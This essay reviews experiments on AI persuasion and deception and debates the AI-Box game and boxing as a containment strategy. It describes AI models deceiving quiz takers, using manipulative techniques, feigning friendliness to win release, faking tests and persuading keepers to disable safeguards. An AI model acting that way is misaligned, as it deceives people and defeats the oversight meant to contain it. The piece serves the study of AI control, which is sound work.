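Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments in which an AI tries to persuade people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States for an online quiz. Some answered ten two-choice questions alone, and others answered them while chatting with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right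 answer or the wrong one. Participants received a standard fee of £5, and the most accurate quiz takers and most persuasive human persuaders earned £10 bonuses.

People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader pushed wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude. When the persuader pushed right answers, it rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. Claude's deception therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the humans' did. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 significantly outdid the humans only at getting people to choose wrong answers.

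A quiz taker is easier to persuade than a gatekeeper. A quiz taker has little attachment to an answer and doesn't know which way the other party is pushing, whereas a gatekeeper knows what the AI party wants. The quiz results give some indication of how much this matters. Claude's lead over the humans started at about 13 points and shrank by about a point per question. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the share of answers that matched the one Claude argued for fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. A gatekeeper starts the game at least as suspicious as those quiz takers had become.

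At the end of 2025, the evidence that AI was more persuasive than people was still mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between the two, although interactive conversations worked better than single messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found much clearer evidence that AI was better, using newer models and better-paid human opponents. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

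In conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes, the debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI moved it 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

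They also found very little sign that any human was exceptionally persuasive. They had picked one group of persuaders from a tournament of 1,154 people, yet the best individual in any group, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of only 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for unrestricted AI. This is not what one would expect if a few people could talk others into anything, although changing someone's opinion of a policy is a different task from talking one's way out of a box.

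The experiment with money is the most relevant to the dispute over stakes. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but the sum at stake was small.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could detect no effect on a new decision to give. SoundLogic also stopped wanting to let the AI out. But a gatekeeper in the AI-Box game loses by agreeing once, so it doesn't help if the effect fades later.

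It is also unclear whether manipulation works better than ordinary advocacy. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They told the model either to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and guilt, or just to pursue a hidden goal without deceiving anyone. On public policy, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of its replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. Participants were also offered small real-money choices about policy, investment and health. Compared with reading one-sided information cards, talking to the model significantly changed only the investment choice, where the bonus was about a dollar.

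A warning may not be enough to protect people from persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers labelled the sponsored products and told participants beforehand that a chatbot would promote some of them. Even then, 55.5% chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without the warning. But these participants were picking a product, and they hadn't resolved beforehand to turn the chatbot down.

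## Do the games count against boxing as a safety strategy?

The games are evidence against a box that one person guards alone, relying on willpower. They are much weaker evidence about better-guarded boxes, because the rules exclude most of the safeguards a careful project would add. The best argument against boxing made on SL4 predates the games and doesn't rely on them.

### A box has to be useful

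In June 2001, nine months before the first game, members of SL4 discussed an "Effective(?) AI Jail". One of them, Jimmy Wales, imagined spending 30 minutes in the box, without a key, with a superintelligence that might or might not be friendly. He talked of firing 11 rounds through its processor.

Carl Feynman replied on 15 June that an AI is easy to keep in a box if nobody ever means to let it out. But he argued that an effective jail also has to allow for release, so he asked when the keepers would let the AI go.

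He then told a story about suspicious keepers who let people in to see the AI one at a time. The first visitor comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire. The second gets advice that saves her marriage, and the third has a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. The fourth starts a movement that brings thousands of people peace of mind, and the fifth has the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI is always nice and never asks to leave.

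The visitors ask the keepers to release the AI. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI can run a mutual fund, the inventor of the pill wants to give it a chemistry lab, and the movement's followers plan a vigil on the keepers' lawn. If the keepers still refuse, their board of directors or the government may overrule them. Once released, the AI soon has billions of dollars and thousands of people who trust it, so if it was only pretending to be nice, it's too late to do anything.

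Feynman said his story needed "no spooky mental control of humans". He thought such control was possible, but left it out because some people disagreed. That makes his argument harder to refute than the one behind the games. Yudkowsky's two defeats don't weaken it, because nobody in the story gives in to persuasion.

The story assumes that the keepers let the AI help people with whatever they like. Keepers who asked it only a few narrow questions would face less pressure to release it, but would also get less out of it. A LessWrong commenter later argued that, at the extreme, sealing an AI in a box and never interacting with it is not much different from not building it.

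SL4 members discussed boxing again in August 2005, in a thread called "Problems with AI-boxing". By 27 August, part of the thread had turned to physics. Phil Goetz worried that a computer simulating a fast spaceship would lose track of small movements on board. Michael Wilson answered that variables with enough range would fix this, and that adding relativity would make a simulated universe harder to compute. The exchange doesn't show what either man thought of boxing.

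### From the game to the strategy

Yudkowsky didn't get his view of boxing from the games. He wrote the December 1999 message about a "mild transhuman" that nobody could keep down in reply to Ken Clements, who said that he and others had found a way around every method they could think of for preventing runaway AI. Yudkowsky answered that "the smarter you are, the worse the problem looks". In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, his standard reply to people who propose a box is "Humans are not secure systems".

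The games were for people who didn't already believe that humans would fail to keep an AI boxed. Yudkowsky told Colin Hales that larger boxes would be moot if there were a clear demonstration that "the humans cannot keep the AI in the box". The five games don't demonstrate that, since the gatekeeper refused to let him out in two of them. At most, they show that some humans sometimes fail to keep another human in the box.

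People usually connect the games to real boxing by arguing that a transhuman AI would succeed more often than Yudkowsky did. That's plausible, but a human's success rate isn't quite a minimum for an AI's. A gatekeeper in the games knows he is playing a game, and a method that depends on this, such as arguing that losing would benefit the public, would be useless to a real AI. The box itself can also limit how much intelligence helps. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that even the most persuasive single-character message won't convince anyone of much, so below some message length, being smarter must stop mattering. Another noted that a superintelligent AI isn't omniscient and might know only what its captors had chosen to tell it.

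Even if the AI rarely succeeds, it may need to succeed only once. A LessWrong commenter argued that if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out, security can be at most 99%. More safeguards don't help if the AI can persuade the keeper to turn them off.

The total risk of release grows with the number of conversations. If each conversation carries an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release is about 63% after 100 conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 97% after a year of daily conversations. To keep the total risk over 100 conversations below 1%, the keepers would need to reduce the risk per conversation to about one in 10,000.

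The 63% figure assumes that the conversations are independent, which they may not be. Suppose the 1% risk means that one keeper in a hundred is persuadable and the other 99 never give in. If the same keeper has all 100 conversations, the total risk is still only 1%. But if the AI learns from each failure, later conversations are more dangerous, and the total could exceed 63%. We can't learn from Yudkowsky's games or anyone else's which case is closer to the truth, because players rarely face the same opponent repeatedly.

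Another reply on LessWrong was that other measures could stop the AI from trying to escape. A prisoner who faces execution for a failed escape might not try one with a 1% chance of working. The first commenter answered that many prisoners have tried when conditions were bad enough, mentioning a man who escaped from a North Korean prison camp, and that the 1% chance only has to be the best option available. The reply was "You try to make the 99% option fairly good."

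This might work on an AI that wants something its keepers can safely give it. But boxing would then depend partly on the AI's goals, and its appeal was supposed to be that it would work regardless of those goals.

### What the rules leave out

The published rules give one gatekeeper sole power over release, and forbid outside advice and independent tests. Anders Sandberg had suggested a committee of gatekeepers to Yudkowsky in July 2002, and Yudkowsky included several kinds of committee in his list of variants for other people to try. In the most complex one, any member is able to free the AI but is permitted to only if all the members agree. The AI can talk to each member in secret, and members can tell each other the truth about these conversations or lie.

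The case for committees came up again in *The AI Box Experiment*, where a user called Byzantine Laser introduced the game to a forum for Eclipse Phase, a science-fiction role-playing game. Another poster, Arenamontanus, passed on a colleague's counterexample from real prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, yet few get out that way, because a prisoner has to persuade a system that can punish disloyal guards and check their decisions. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wants to help a prisoner still has to get him past the front door, where someone who hardly knows the prisoner is on duty. For an AI, that would mean giving control of its outside links to people who have little or no contact with it.

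A third poster observed that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time but never get the keys to the cells. Wales's visitor to the box had no key either. In the game, the person who talks to the AI also holds the key, an arrangement that prisons avoid.

How much a committee helps depends on who can open the box and whether its members think independently. The table extends the 1% example to a committee of three.

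| Who can release the AI | Chance per conversation | Chance of at least one release in 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper | 1% | 63% |
| Any one of three keepers, judging independently | 3% | 95% |
| Three keepers who must all agree, judging independently | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Three keepers who must all agree, where the other two each have a 50% chance of following the first | 0.25% | 22% |

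Giving more people a key makes the box less safe. Requiring everyone's agreement makes it thousands of times safer, but most of that benefit disappears if the members tend to follow each other. Real committees surely fall between the last two rows. Arenamontanus, who liked the prison example, also warned that badly organised groups can be very stupid, and that nobody yet understands how to build smart ones.

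LessWrong readers had the same disagreement in 2013. One wrote that a security-minded person would at least require several people to be present and a significant number of them to agree to a release, since a mutually suspicious group is much harder to convince than one person. This reader didn't blame Yudkowsky, who was testing a level of security that people had actually proposed. Another reader compared adding a committee to raising a five-inch fence by half an inch, because a sufficiently advanced AI would understand a group of brains about as well as it understood one.

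A more interesting objection to adding layers is that the original boxers may not learn much from being wrong. They were very confident, and the games surprised them. If they add a committee and become just as confident again, they could go on doing this forever. That's a fair criticism of their confidence, but it doesn't show that the committee is useless.

The ban on independent tests matters at least as much as the ban on committees. Without tests, a gatekeeper has no reliable evidence about whether the AI is safe, so the sensible policy is never to release it. A real project would have tests of some kind, and if they were any good, some releases would be justified. Yudkowsky's rule fits an AI advanced enough to fake test results better than it fits a less advanced one.

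Real keepers could also train. One critic on LessWrong expected them to practise on AI-Box games and read transcripts of earlier games, which the secrecy rule keeps private. Arenamontanus doubted this would be enough, because the known tactics are ones humans can think of. He compared the project to chimps building a trap for humans and testing it on other chimps.

Hales rejected both the game as evidence and boxing itself, for a different reason. He told Yudkowsky in July 2002 that the scenario was "nice as a game but flawed as a potential real situation". He believed that an AI has to learn niceness by being out in the world from its first day, and that locking one up was likely to produce an AI worth fearing.

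### More to lose and more to gain

A cash bet makes the game more like the real case by giving the gatekeeper something to lose, but less like it because the keeper of a real AI would also have something to gain. Shulman called the comparison "something of a two-edged sword" for that reason.

Suppose a keeper thinks the AI is friendly with probability *q*. Releasing a friendly AI would do an amount of good *B*, and releasing an unfriendly one an amount of harm *L*. Release is worth it on average if *qB* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the harm would be 99 times as large as the good, the keeper should be at least 99% sure. One poster on the Eclipse Phase forum guessed that many guards would settle for a 50% chance, given what a superintelligence could offer them. A 50% threshold makes sense only if the possible good is at least as large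 as the possible harm, which is hard to believe if the harm includes human extinction.

In a game played for $5,000, the gatekeeper gains nothing by releasing a friendly AI, so *B* is zero and no amount of evidence about the AI would make release worthwhile. The bet recreates the fear of a bad outcome but not the temptation of a good one, and that temptation drives Feynman's story. A real AI could influence the keeper's estimates of both *q* and *B*. The AI's losses in the high-stakes games therefore don't show that real stakes would protect a real keeper.

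A commenter in the 2013 discussion tried to fix this after noticing that the game gives gatekeepers no reason to listen. In the commenter's version, the AI can type any number of dollar signs, which stand for useful concessions. The best gatekeeper collects the most dollar signs and then destroys the AI, and any gatekeeper who releases it loses. This would reward gatekeepers for getting some use out of the boxed AI, but still not for recognising a friendly one.

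Real keepers would also have to hold out for much longer. Datawitch, who lost as a gatekeeper in 2024, gave this as one reason the game is easier than the real job. A keeper who worked 2,000 hours a year would go through the equivalent of 1,000 two-hour games. But that keeper could take breaks, ask for help and hand over to a colleague, none of which a player can do.

Datawitch took the fact that human players ever win with such handicaps as at least weak evidence against boxing. But Datawitch was certain beforehand that a real superintelligence could break out, and said that winning wouldn't have changed that.

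### The gatekeeper who still favours boxing

Shulman opened the box for Yudkowsky but still favoured boxing. He said the game provides "a bit of evidence" but doesn't show that boxing is useless, especially if the word covers other limits on what an AI can do. He expected such controls to work better on modestly superintelligent systems, and thought they took little enough effort to be worth trying on a wider range. By his account, almost everyone he had talked to about it at the Singularity Institute and at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, agreed. LessWrong's *AI Boxing* entry similarly says that a box probably won't hold an AI with general intelligence in the long term, but may add some safety while people develop a friendly one.

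A chess comparison from another LessWrong commenter helps explain why a box that would eventually fail might still be worth having. Stockfish, a chess program, would beat the commenter 100 times in a row even without its queen, but the commenter usually wins if it also plays without its rooks. Restrictions can matter a lot when the gap in ability isn't too large. The repeated-attempts calculation also favours using a boxed AI sparingly, since ten conversations with a 1% risk each carry a total risk of just under 10%.

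Some defenders of the game never claimed that it refuted all this. One called it a dramatisation meant to show that boxing is hard, and said it was useless for analysing a realistic superintelligence in a box. Another described it as an existence proof against one claim, that no amount of social skill could get an AI out. On this view, the possibility of better boxes is irrelevant to what the game shows. A critic replied that an experiment can be badly designed whatever one thinks of boxing, and gave the example of using a coin toss to test whether an AI gets out.

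The game does test the claim it was designed for, "I can always just say no", and three of the five gatekeepers let the AI out. But people have drawn broader conclusions from it. After OpenAI had experimented with WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, one LessWrong commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had played twice and won both times. The commenter said the community mostly stopped talking about boxing after that and put no pressure on AI companies to contain their systems. This summary left out the three later games, including both defeats. Another commenter disputed it, saying that people agreed a box wouldn't hold for long but disagreed about whether to use one in the meantime to gain some months or years.

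In 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and the leading models work as agents rather than through a single text channel with a gatekeeper. Datawitch wrote in 2024 that OpenAI and Google gave their AIs internet access within months of launching them. Limits on what a particular agent can reach are still useful, but the game's all-or-nothing decision is a poor model of how companies set them. Companies gave the models this access because people wanted what the models could do, which is closer to Feynman's story than to anything in Yudkowsky's rules.
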